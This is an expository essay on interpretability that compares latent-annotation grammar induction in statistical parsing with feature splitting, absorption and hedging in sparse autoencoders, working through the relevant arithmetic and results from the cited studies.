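# What latent-annotation grammar induction teaches about judging learned feature hierarchies in neural networks

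## How parsers split grammatical categories and how sparse autoencoders learn features

A parser is a program that takes a sentence and returns its grammatical structure, usually as a tree. Since the early 1990s most parsers have been statistical. Their builders start from a treebank, a corpus of sentences with hand-made parse trees, and estimate from it how often each kind of phrase takes each possible form. The usual English treebank is the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank. Its trees use 27 phrasal labels and 45 part-of-speech tags, including NP for noun phrases and DT for determiners such as *the* or *this*. These categories proved too coarse for accurate parsing, and from 2005 researchers trained parsers that split them automatically into hidden subcategories.

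Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came later and serve a different purpose. A neural language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in a list seldom has one clear meaning. An SAE rebuilds each list from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, and researchers try to work out what an entry represents by looking at the text that activates it. When they enlarge the dictionary, several narrower entries tend to replace a broad one.

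Both methods therefore produce broad and narrow classes that nobody specified beforehand. A given class may reflect something real about the language or the network, or it may be an accident of the fitting. Parsing researchers faced this problem first. Whether their answers are useful for SAEs depends on how similar the two methods are, and they are less similar than they first appear.

### Grammars read off a treebank

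Take the sentence *the cat grinned*. Its tree has a sentence node, S, at the top, then a noun phrase and a verb phrase, then a determiner, a noun and a verb, and at the bottom the words. Six rules build it:

- S → NP VP
- NP → DT N
- VP → V
- DT → the
- N → cat
- V → grinned

The rules are context-free, so a rule for NP can apply to any NP, whatever surrounds it. A probabilistic context-free grammar gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of the rules that expand a given category add up to one. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it. To parse a sentence, the parser looks for the most probable tree with that sentence's words at the bottom.

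*PCFG Models of Linguistic Tree Representations* (Johnson, 1998) describes the standard way to estimate a rule's probability, which is to divide the number of times the rule occurs in the treebank by the number of times its left-hand category occurs. These estimates maximize the likelihood of the treebank. In the Wall Street Journal trees, the rule NP → NP PP has an estimated probability of 0.112, so about one noun phrase in nine consists of a smaller noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, as in *the cat on the mat*.

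Grammars of this kind parse badly because they are context-free. Once a node has the label NP, nothing above it in the tree affects what goes below it. Johnson describes the label as a "communication channel" between the phrase and the rest of the tree, but the label NP carries little information. For example, it does not distinguish subjects from objects, although Klein and Manning report in *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing* (2003) that a subject noun phrase is 8.7 times more likely than an object noun phrase to be just a pronoun. The raw grammar has a single probability for "an NP is just a pronoun", which averages the two cases and is too low for subjects and too high for objects.

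Johnson found that a grammar estimated from a treebank can prevent a parser from returning some of the treebank's own structures. When two prepositional phrases modify one noun phrase, the treebank's annotators put them side by side, which requires the rule NP → NP PP PP, with probability 0.006. But two applications of NP → NP PP cover the same material with probability 0.112 × 0.112, or about 0.0125, which is about twice as high. A parser that returns the most probable tree will therefore never return the annotators' structure, even though the grammar's probabilities came from their trees. The grammar has one label for both the inner and outer noun phrases, so it can apply NP → NP PP repeatedly, one inside another. Johnson counted 1,327 rules out of 14,962 that could never appear in a most probable parse for reasons of this kind.

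### Splitting by hand

Johnson's remedy was parent annotation, which extends each node's label with the label of the node directly above it. A noun phrase under S, typically a subject, becomes NP^S, and one under a verb phrase, typically an object, becomes NP^VP. The program then estimates a grammar as before, parses with it, and removes the added labels before scoring. Precision (the share of the parser's phrases that are also in the treebank's trees) rose from 73.5 to 80.0 percent, and recall (the share of the treebank's phrases that the parser recovered) rose from 69.7 to 79.2 percent.

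The grammar also grew to 22,773 rules. Because their probabilities were all estimated from the same treebank, each estimate rested on fewer examples. Johnson describes this as a tradeoff between bias and variance, in which finer labels allow a more accurate model but make each estimated probability less reliable. Every later method for splitting categories, and arguably every choice of dictionary size for an SAE, is a way of making this tradeoff.

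Klein and Manning took the manual approach much further. They studied their parser's mistakes, proposed linguistically motivated splits, and kept those that helped on a small development set. For example, they split the tag IN, which covers prepositions (*of*, *from*), complementizers (*that*) and subordinating conjunctions (*while*), into six tags. They also marked possessive noun phrases and separated finite verb phrases from infinitives. They let splits single out function words such as *but* or *be*, but never content words such as *stocks*.

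On the development set, Klein and Manning's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 72.62 for the raw treebank grammar to 87.04 with all the splits in place. They report a final test F1 of 86.36 in their abstract, and 86.32 for sentences of up to 40 words and 85.7 for sentences of up to 100 in their results section. Splitting verb phrases by type added 1.36 points when it was the only change to their baseline, but 2.66 points when it followed the earlier splits. The value of a split therefore depends on the other splits in the grammar, which matters to anyone who judges categories one at a time.

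### Hidden subcategories and how EM finds them

The next step was to learn the splits from the treebank. *Probabilistic CFG with latent annotations* (Matsuzaki, Miyao and Tsujii, 2005) split every category into the same number of numbered subcategories, up to sixteen. With sixteen, NP becomes NP-1 to NP-16. The numbers only distinguish subcategories within a category, so NP-3 has no connection to VP-3. The subcategories are called "latent annotations" or "hidden subcategories" because the treebank does not record which one any node has.

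Write x₁ to x₆ for the unknown subcategories of the six labelled nodes in *the cat grinned*. If they were known, the probability of the tree T with its annotations X would be an ordinary product:

P(T[X]) = π(S[x₁]) × β(S[x₁] → NP[x₂] VP[x₃]) × β(NP[x₂] → DT[x₄] N[x₅]) × β(DT[x₄] → the) × β(N[x₅] → cat) × β(VP[x₃] → V[x₆]) × β(V[x₆] → grinned)

Here π is the probability that a tree starts with that kind of S, and β is the probability of a rule. Since the annotations are not known, the probability of the tree that the treebank does record is the sum over all the ways of filling them in:

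P(T) = Σ P(T[X]), over all assignments X

With sixteen subcategories per category, six nodes allow 16⁶ assignments, or nearly 17 million. The program avoids listing them all by working upward from the words and storing one number per subcategory at each node. For trees with two-way branching, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

Training must find values of π and β that make the treebank as probable as possible. Simple counting no longer works, because no tree in the treebank contains an NP-3. Matsuzaki and colleagues used expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for models with hidden parts, which alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, the program uses the current rule probabilities to compute how probable each subcategory is for each node in each training tree, given the whole tree. A noun phrase might have a 70 percent probability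 of being NP-1 and a 30 percent probability of being NP-2. In the maximization step, the program counts rules as Johnson did, except that this noun phrase adds 0.7 to the tally for NP-1 and 0.3 to the tally for NP-2. It then repeats both steps with the new probabilities until the likelihood stops improving.

A small imbalance is enough to start this process. Suppose the random starting values make NP-1 slightly more likely than NP-2 to occur under S, and also slightly more likely to consist of a pronoun. The expectation step will then assign more than half of each subject pronoun to NP-1. The recount ties NP-1 more strongly to subjects and pronouns, and the next round widens the gap. The procedure uses no labels for "subject" or "object". However, EM only finds a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest one, and different starting values may lead to a different maximum.

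Matsuzaki and colleagues reached an F1 of 86.6 on sentences of up to 40 words, level with Klein and Manning's hand-made grammar. They still relied on some manual knowledge, using hand-written rules to find the head of each phrase when they broke long grammar rules into two-part ones. The hidden annotations also made parsing harder. Finding the single most probable tree under such a grammar is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case), so their parser used an approximation.

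Giving every category the same number of subcategories is wasteful. The comma tag needs only one, because it almost always produces a comma, while nouns and verbs can use dozens. Petrov, Barrett and colleagues (2006), in *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation*, addressed this with split-merge training. They started with a bare grammar of 98 symbols, split each symbol in two, added 1 percent randomness so that the halves could diverge, and ran EM. They then estimated how much likelihood the training trees would lose if each new pair were merged again, and undid the half of the splits with the smallest losses. Six rounds produced 1,043 symbols and an F1 of 90.2 on sentences of up to 40 words. Because each round starts from the previous one, the subcategories form a hierarchy. The determiner tag, for example, first split into one subcategory for articles and another for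 words like *this* and *some*, and the next round separated *the* from *a* and demonstratives from quantifiers.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

SAEs address a different problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is a poor unit of analysis because it responds to unrelated inputs. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space, so that any one neuron contributes to many directions. If so, researchers should look for the directions, and there may be far more of them than neurons.

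The SAE is a small network that searches for them. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give its basic form. Let z be the vector of d activations that the language model produces for one token at one layer. The encoder turns z into a much longer vector h with m entries:

h(z) = σ(z·W_enc + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc a learned offset, and σ a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Each entry of h tells how active one learned feature is on this token. The number m is the SAE's width. The decoder then tries to recover the original vector:

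ẑ = h(z)·W_dec + b_dec

Each row of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature, so the reconstruction ẑ is a sum of directions, each weighted by its feature's activation. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small on a great many tokens:

L(z) = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, a constant α times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of h. The penalty favours solutions in which only a few features are active on each token. Without it, an SAE this wide could copy its input without separating it into features. A larger α gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Some SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest entries of h, setting the rest to zero.

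The SAE's loss has no term for whether a feature means anything, and it does not determine which features the SAE should have. Potts (2026), in the annotated song lyrics *Methodological disaster zone*, points out that the features are not uniquely determined even with perfect reconstruction and a fixed level of sparsity. The penalty can also be the same whether one feature represents a concept or several share it, as long as total activation is equal. Grammar training has a similar problem because the likelihood has many peaks.

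Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activation vectors and widths from 512 to 131,072. They found that related features formed clusters that grew with the width, which they call feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 had three, which fired mostly on letters, mostly on digits, and on strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. With 16,384 features there were many more. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the split of "math" into "algebra" and "geometry" as the typical pattern. It also reports that splitting can leave a general feature failing to fire on some of its cases because a more specific feature fires instead, a failure it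 calls absorption.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of fine features which an unlimited dictionary would recover, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes this set, with each broad feature covering several fine ones. If so, the dictionary's exact width matters little. But the fact that base64 features multiply with width does not by itself establish the conjecture, because a program given more categories to fill will find more distinctions in any sufficiently varied data, and some of them may be unimportant to the network.

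### The correspondence and where it breaks down

No published work appears to compare latent-annotation grammars and SAEs at length, so the pairing in the table is an inference from the two literatures. "Parent" here means the broader class that a finer one refines, although in "parent annotation" it means the node above in a sentence's tree.

| | Latent-annotation grammar | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
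| Object modelled | Sentences with their parse trees | Activations of a trained neural network |
| Objective | Highest likelihood of the training trees | Low reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty |
| Unit | Subcategory, such as NP-3, with its own rule probabilities | Learned feature, with its direction and its activations |
| Parent | A treebank category; in split-merge training also a subcategory from an earlier round | None supplied; researchers look for one by comparing features |
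| Origin of finer units | Splitting the existing ones and retraining | Usually a separate, wider SAE |
| Units active at once | Exactly one per tree node | Several per token, out of hundreds or many thousands |

The difference in the last row limits the comparison most. During training, EM may give a noun phrase some probability of being NP-1 and some of being NP-2, but in any fully annotated tree it is one or the other. A distinction that cuts across the other subcategories therefore has to be repeated inside each. In the grammar that Petrov and colleagues inspected, for example, capitalized and lower-case forms got separate subcategories within the definite articles, within the demonstratives and so on, because a node could not be "demonstrative" and "capitalized" independently. In an SAE, one feature for capital letters and another for demonstratives could both be active on *This*. A count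 of subcategories thus exaggerates the number of distinctions in a way that a count of features need not. When an SAE does contain a separate feature for each combination, the cause cannot be a rule that only one feature may be active at a time, because SAEs have no such rule.

Exclusive classes also make a split easy to describe. Two new subcategories replace the old one, and every noun phrase that belonged to the old one belongs to one of them. Saying that an SAE feature "split" is an interpretation, because in a wider SAE the broad feature may persist beside narrower ones that fire on the same tokens, persist but stop firing on some of its tokens, or disappear.

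A split-merge grammar records the parent of every subcategory. The top level comes from the treebank, so NP-3 is a kind of NP by construction, and training records each further level as it creates it. Petrov and colleagues kept the treebank's labels because parsers are scored on recovering them, but they remark that for modelling text alone it could make sense to erase the labels and let EM find better ones. The top-level parents are in that sense a convention of the annotators, though an agreed one. For SAEs, Bricken and colleagues had to reconstruct the links. They compared features from separate dictionaries by how similarly the two were active on the tokens where one of them fired, and drew a link when the similarity passed about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph rich but small enough to read. The resulting structure was "more complex than a tree", since features could both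 split and merge from one dictionary width to the next. Before asking whether an SAE feature was divided well, one must therefore show that the supposed parent and its children belong together, a step that isn't needed for NP in a grammar. The answer may change with the measure or the threshold.

Grammars and SAEs also differ in what they model. A grammar models the text directly, so if NP-1 and NP-2 have different rule probabilities, the difference affects the probabilities of trees. An SAE models another model, and its standard loss measures how well it reconstructs that model's activation vectors. A feature can track a real regularity in the text and improve the reconstruction even if the language model makes little or no use of it. SAE features therefore have to be checked against both the text and the network, while earlier work on grammars had to check categories only against the text.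 Because training ignores a feature's effects on the language model's output, Bricken and colleagues treat those effects as an independent check.

Neither literature is clear about how real its units are meant to be. Petrov, in *Generative and Discriminative Latent Variable Grammars*, describes the treebank's trees as "a coarse trace of the true underlying processes", which suggests that the subcategories are meant to approximate those processes. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic on whether networks are made of features or features are "a convenient post-hoc description". Both fields also lack ground-truth labels for their units, which Shu and colleagues note makes SAEs hard to evaluate. Parsers can be scored with F1, but the program removes the subcategories first, so NP-3 is scored only as NP. The treebank therefore can't be used to check whether NP-3 is correct, just as a corpus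 of web text can't be used to check whether a feature is.

### The nearest published links

Potts names sparse coding methods as the predecessors of SAEs, such as K-SVD and SPINE, a 2017 system that applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors. The papers that come closest to combining grammars with the interpretation of neural networks use grammars as a source of text whose structure is known.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, ran five rounds of Petrov and colleagues' split-merge method on 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. This turned the 96 original categories into 718, with 2.5 million rules. They then trained small language models on 7.5 million sentences generated from this grammar. Because the grammar defines the true probability of every next word, they could compute the best perplexity any model could achieve (lower is better), which was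 183.1. A model with the GPT-2 architecture reached 192.8. They also trained a classifier to read each word's part of speech from the activations of a second model, of the DeBERTa type, and the classifier was right about 90 percent of the time. They trained no SAEs, but hoped others would apply mechanistic interpretability to the same setup.

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models of grammar-generated text. Their grammars were much simpler, with ordinary categories and no hidden subcategories. They covered two kinds of matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and a fragment of English limited to subject-verb-object sentences. The SAEs that kept only the k largest activations contained a feature for each part of speech in the English fragment, while those trained with the sparsity penalty consistently failed to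 yield interpretable features. Menon and colleagues then fixed the adjective feature's activation at values from strongly negative to strongly positive while the model generated text. If the model relied on that feature, the proportion of adjectives or the grammaticality of the sentences should have changed, but neither changed visibly.

The gap between text and network appears here even though the categories are beyond dispute. "Adjective" is a symbol in the grammar that produced the training text, and the feature fires only on adjectives, yet changing it has no noticeable effect on what the model writes. Two-layer models of toy languages may be a poor guide to large models, and the intervention tested only single features at one layer. Neither paper tried the obvious way to bring the two fields together, which would be to train SAEs on a model like Jumelet and Zuidema's. The learned features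 could then be compared with the 718 categories that generated the model's training text and with the hierarchy of splits that produced those categories.

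## Theory and artificial data: which distinctions the training objectives reward

If an SAE trained on such a model failed to find one of the 718 categories, the model might not represent that category, or it might represent it but the SAE's training favoured other features. Telling which is true requires knowing which distinctions the SAE's training objective rewards. Parser training raises the same issue in a simpler form, since the likelihood, like the SAE's objective, has no term for meaning.

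### What a split must do to raise a grammar's likelihood

Suppose a treebank contains 200 noun phrases, 100 subjects and 100 objects. Forty of the subjects and five of the objects consist of only a pronoun, a ratio close to the one Klein and Manning measured. With a single NP category, the best estimate of the probability that a noun phrase is only a pronoun is 45/200, or 0.225.

If the grammar instead has two subcategories, with every subject in NP-1 and every object in NP-2, the pronoun probability becomes 0.40 for NP-1 and 0.05 for NP-2. The log-likelihood of the treebank rises by about 19.5 (in natural logarithms), so the split grammar makes these trees nearly 300 million times more probable. The split doesn't lower the probability of any other part of the trees, because the rule above each noun phrase already determines whether it is a subject or an object.

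Suppose instead that 22.5 percent of noun phrases are pronouns in both positions. The grammar can still separate pronouns from full noun phrases by making NP-1 always a pronoun and NP-2 never one. The rule above the noun phrase then introduces NP-1 with probability 0.225 and NP-2 otherwise. The probability of a pronoun is 0.225 × 1, the same as before the split. The likelihood therefore does not change, although the distinction between pronouns and full noun phrases is one of the clearest in English grammar.

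A formula that Jumelet and Zuidema use to predict a hidden word from the rest of its sentence shows why the two cases differ. In words, it reads:

P(word | rest of sentence) = Σ P(category j | rest of sentence) × P(word | category j), over all categories j

The same holds for whole phrases as for words. A phrase's surroundings affect its contents only through its category, so a split can help only if the subcategories differ both in where they occur and in what they contain. The gain is at most the number of noun phrases times the mutual information between surroundings and contents (how much knowing one tells you about the other). In the example, this limit is 200 × 0.097, or 19.5, and two subcategories are enough to reach it.

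A distinction can raise the likelihood even if it has no name. In a financial newspaper, the noun phrases that follow *rose* and *fell* might often contain percentages. A subcategory for them would raise the likelihood for the same reason that "subject" does, although it would mix syntax with topic in a way that no grammar book describes. A subcategory therefore shouldn't be dismissed as noise just because linguists cannot name it.

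Some subcategories, however, are noise. Even if subjects and objects had identical pronoun rates in English, a sample of 200 would rarely have exactly equal rates, and the split grammar would fit the accidental difference. The average log-likelihood gain from such accidents is about 0.5, much smaller than 19.5. But a real grammar has many rules, and each is another chance to fit an accidental difference.

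### Several grammars for the same data

The numbers attached to subcategories are arbitrary. Swapping the names NP-1 and NP-2 throughout a grammar changes no probabilities, and a category with sixteen subcategories can have them numbered in 16! (about 21 trillion) ways. This causes problems only if someone assumes that NP-3 in one grammar matches NP-3 in another.

A less harmless ambiguity remains after one has allowed for renaming. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, in sufficient quantity, determine its parameters. The two-subcategory grammar for the 200 noun phrases is not identifiable. Each row of this table gives a different grammar, and all three reproduce the observed pronoun rates of 40 percent for subjects and 5 percent for objects:

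| Share of subjects in NP-1 | Share of objects in NP-1 | Pronoun rate of NP-1 | Pronoun rate of NP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40% | 5% |
| 40% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Someone reading the phrases in NP-1 would call it "subject" in the top row and "pronoun" in the middle row. In the bottom row, NP-1 contains mostly subjects, half of them pronouns, and the reader would probably struggle to name it. Yet the likelihood is the same in all three rows. The grammar has four adjustable probabilities and only two observed rates to fit, so a family of solutions fits the data equally well.

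More evidence about each phrase reduces the ambiguity. Suppose we know three yes-or-no facts about every noun phrase, and these facts are independent within a subcategory. Their eight possible combinations give seven free proportions, and a model with two subcategories also has seven adjustable probabilities (one for the share of NP-1, and three for each subcategory). In most cases the data then determine the subcategories, apart from their names. Context-free grammars provide similar evidence, because a two-part phrase has its surroundings, its left part and its right part, which are independent once the subcategories are known. Researchers can study how much ambiguity remains in a particular treebank by retraining from different starting points.

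The numbering of SAE features is also arbitrary, but the sparsity penalty removes one kind of ambiguity. Suppose a network represents two properties by perpendicular unit vectors, *g* and *s*, and the properties usually occur separately. A dictionary with entries for *g* and *s* reproduces *g* with a total activation of 1. If both entries are rotated by 45 degrees, the dictionary can reproduce *g* just as accurately, but only by activating both entries at about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the first dictionary, whose entries match the underlying features.

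Chanin and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that this can work. They gave four underlying features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, made one active on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each, and trained an SAE with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

### How the penalty empties a general feature

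The result changes when one feature implies another. Let *g* be a general feature such as "starts with S" and *s* a specific one such as "the word *short*". Then *s* never occurs without *g*, and the network's activation vector on the word *short* is *g* + *s*. An SAE with an entry for each direction reproduces this vector with two activations of 1, which sum to 2.

The SAE could instead have an entry pointing along *g* + *s*. Since SAE training usually holds every dictionary direction to length 1, the entry is (*g* + *s*)/√2 and needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, but the penalty is about 30 percent smaller with this entry. The entry for *g* still works as before on other words that start with S. The dictionary with the smaller penalty therefore shows absorption, because it has a feature that looks like "starts with S" but does not activate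 on *short*.

Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the specific entry points along *s* + 0.5*g*, an input with both features needs an activation of 1.12 from that entry and 0.5 from the general entry, for a total of 1.62. Each further tilt towards *g* lowers the total until the general entry no longer fires on such inputs. With the simulation's firing rates, complete absorption would reduce the average penalty for the two features from 0.30 to 0.27 per input, with no loss in reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found this solution when they changed the simulation so that the second feature occurred only together with the first. The entry for the first feature fired only when the second was absent, and the entry for the second pointed along the sum of both directions. The SAE still recovered the two features outside the hierarchy perfectly.

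In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) restate the argument as a formal result. They point out that the result compares solutions only along a single path, from no absorption to complete absorption, so it does not prove that the best possible dictionary shows absorption. They also note that the argument needs only two perpendicular directions, so it does not depend on superposition.

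*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general argument. It derives conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming anything about how the data arose. One consequence is that an optimal feature never turns on only while another is active, as a specific feature does beside its general one. The reason is the same as in the example. If *g* is active whenever *s* is, one can always tilt the entry for *s* a little towards *g* and reduce the activation of *g* to compensate. If *s* sometimes occurred alone, the compensation would require a negative activation, which SAEs do not allow, so the tilt would cause an error. Mutually exclusive features such as "mammal" and "fish" are stable for many arrangements of their directions, so the lowest level of a hierarchy can be stable under the objective while the level above it is unstable.

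Feature splitting then looks like complete absorption. Suppose specific features cover every case of a general one, as "digits in base64" and "letters in base64" might cover most base64 text. If each specific feature absorbs the general direction, the general entry no longer fires in any of those cases. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence against hierarchies inside the network, because dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies".

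The theory describes an idealized SAE that finds the best activations for every input, with a penalty on their sum. Real encoders are less flexible, but Dorrell found that real SAEs met the conditions on their training data and increasingly failed to meet them on data further from it. A similar pressure applies to SAEs that keep only the *k* largest activations, since a single entry for *g* + *s* uses one of the *k* places, while separate entries for *g* and *s* use two.

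Subcategories in grammars can have gaps that look similar. In the grammar that Petrov and colleagues inspected, a subcategory that seems to be "definite article" leaves out the capitalized *The*, which has its own subcategory. But the record of splits links the two, and a treebank category always applies when one of its subcategories does. An SAE has no such record, so someone who looks only at the words on which the "starts with S" feature fires cannot see its gap.

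### Splits with no distinction behind them

The specific features in these examples do exist, but *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) shows that an SAE's objective can favour further splits even when there is nothing to distinguish. Its artificial data consist of two equally large clouds of points, each spread evenly in all directions around its centre (a mixture of two isotropic Gaussians). The ideal dictionary has two entries, one per cloud, yet a random dictionary with enough entries has a lower total loss, even with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues describe the experiment as using 1,000 random entries in 100 dimensions, and report that the random dictionary had the lower loss at every tested penalty weight up to about 7. This is narrower than the original claim that a suitable random dictionary exists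 for any weight.

A rough calculation helps explain the result. Most of the variation in such data is scatter around the centres. If the scatter has variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions, a two-entry dictionary leaves an average squared error of almost 100. Among 1,000 random directions, the one that best matches a given point's scatter typically accounts for about 10 of that 100. The extra entries therefore reduce the error by recording each point's position more precisely, even though none of them corresponds to a group of points.

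Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small. Their task presents two names, repeats one of them, and requires the model to supply the other. The model uses a binary fact: whether the name it must supply came first or second when the two were introduced. Their SAEs spread this fact over ten or more features, which fired on small and mostly separate sets of sentences with no discernible theme. The features were more similar across training runs and across datasets than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain the splitting. Makelov and colleagues allow that the SAE may not have failed, because the sparsest description of the model's state may not include the binary fact. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that the split features have separate causal roles and did not find one.

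Testing on held-out data can detect superfluous subcategories in a grammar, but it would not detect a wrong SAE dictionary. If text really came from a grammar with two kinds of noun phrase, then with unlimited data no grammar with 1,000 kinds could have a higher likelihood, because the true distribution already gives the highest possible average log-likelihood. Superfluous subcategories can raise the likelihood only by fitting accidents of the training sample, and this will show up on held-out sentences. Real text does not come from a context-free grammar, so further splits can keep raising the likelihood for a long time. The random SAE dictionary scores better than the correct one even with unlimited data, so it would also score better on held-out data.

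The scatter in the two clouds was meaningless by design, but a similar problem arises in language models with variation that is meaningful. Several studies have found that models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved arrangements for days, colours, ages and temperatures in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and moving the model's activations from one value to the next changed its output smoothly. A circle lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions (with positive and negative values) can describe every point on it, but an SAE's training objective can reward using more.

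The arithmetic is the same as for absorption. A point on a circle of radius 1, halfway between two perpendicular directions, needs activations of 0.71 and 0.71, or 1.41 in total. An entry that points straight at it needs only 1. The same reduction is possible at every other point between existing entries, so the objective rewards adding entries all the way round the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) turn this into a proof in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They show that, for a feature with *d* ≥ 2 dimensions, a dictionary containing the correct *d* perpendicular directions is not a minimum of the objective, because a continuous path leads from it to a strictly lower loss.

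They also count how many entries the feature requires. If at most *k* entries may be active for it at once, with *k* smaller than *d*, then reproducing every point at distance *t* from the origin to within an error ε takes at least

C × (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

entries, where C does not depend on ε. With *k* = 1, making the error ten times smaller takes about ten times as many entries for a two-dimensional feature and a hundred times as many for a three-dimensional one. Once *k* reaches *d*, just *d* entries suffice with no error. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that the penalty drives training towards the expensive case of *k* = 1. Their proof treats one feature in isolation, with its values spread evenly over a circle or sphere, and real features are unlikely to be so regular.

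Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data in which each input was a sum of points from several known curved shapes in 128 dimensions. They varied how many of an SAE's 512 entries could be active at once. With about four, small groups of entries each covered a whole shape. With fewer, the SAE split shapes among unrelated entries, and with more it spread them over many redundant ones. The researchers note that many different sets of local entries are equally valid for the same shape. The entries are therefore not identifiable for curved features, even though the penalty makes them identifiable for independent directions.

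Grammars also have to divide gradual variation into discrete categories. If the share of pronouns rose smoothly across many kinds of surroundings, sixteen subcategories would divide it into at most sixteen steps, and the boundaries would mean little. Neighbouring learned features may likewise be slices of one continuous property. But the number of slices a grammar can usefully have depends on how much better they predict the text, while for the idealized SAE it depends on geometry. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, the loss is lowest when every separate direction in the data has its own entry. This counts against the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of fine features.

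Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy, the subspace-aware SAE, replaces each single direction with a block of several. The encoder keeps the few blocks with the strongest response, but this selection does not limit how many directions an active block uses. A separate penalty limits the number of dimensions used in each block. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature and a stated range of penalty weights, the best solution assigns the whole feature to one block.

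On GPT-2 Small, their SAE scored 6.6 percent on a measure of absorption, against 37.2 percent for an existing standard SAE trained on twice as much data. On Mistral-7B, the scores were 18.3 and 24.0 percent. The existing SAEs also differed in other respects, so a comparison at one layer of GPT-2, with the same data for every design, is more informative. There the absorption score was 0.046, against 0.114 for the best standard design. Automatic descriptions predicted the features about as well as they did for the two strongest standard SAEs, with a score of 0.833 against 0.831 and 0.840. The blocks therefore reduced absorption, as the theory predicts, but did not make the features easier to describe.

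### Too few features, and a second meaning of "absorption"

A dictionary can also be too narrow. Suppose the SAE in the earlier example has only one entry for both the general feature *g*, present on 25 percent of inputs, and the specific feature *s*, present on 5 percent and only together with *g*. If the entry points along *g*, the SAE misses *s* and the average squared error is 0.050. The best single direction is about 0.97*g* + 0.23*s*, which lowers the error to 0.038. The learned feature therefore adds a little of *s* to the reconstruction even when *s* is absent.

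Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect hedging in 2025. Shi and colleagues report that it is stronger in narrower dictionaries and that it comes from the reconstruction term, as it does in the calculation here, which uses no penalty. They add that calling it an error assumes a target. If the network merges two correlated properties into one direction, a dictionary that merges them describes the network correctly.

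Hedging also occurs in grammars when a category is too broad and averages over its cases. The unsplit NP had a pronoun probability of 0.225, which was wrong for both subjects and objects. Splitting the broad unit fixes this in both fields, but in SAEs the wider dictionary leaves room for the opposite fault, absorption.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when one shared direction represents a family of related concepts with a lower loss than separate entries do. In their model, the direction of each child concept (*apple*, *pear*) is v + αr, where v is a unit vector shared by the whole family, r is a unit vector specific to that child, and α sets the size of the child-specific part. The vector v and all the r vectors are perpendicular to one another. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty λ for every active entry, whatever the size of its activation.

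Suppose *k* children are present at once. A dictionary with an entry for each child reproduces the input exactly and costs λk. A dictionary with only v makes an error of α²k and has one active entry, so it costs α²k + λ. The shared direction is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k−1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of children grows. The shared direction replaces the children more readily when more of them occur together.

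Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for this outcome, in which the general direction survives and the specific entries disappear. Chanin and colleagues use it for a general feature that stops activating because a specific one includes its direction. In the formula, with one child at a time (*k* = 1), the shared direction is never among the optimal entries, whatever the charge. The optimal entries are the child directions v + αr, and each contains the parent direction, just as the entry for *short* contained "starts with S". What *HiPACE* treats as the absence of absorption is thus very close to what Chanin and colleagues mean by absorption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the notions differ and warn against carrying claims from one to the other.

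The threshold matched all 30 artificial settings to within 15 percent. That check computed the same two losses for each sample, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

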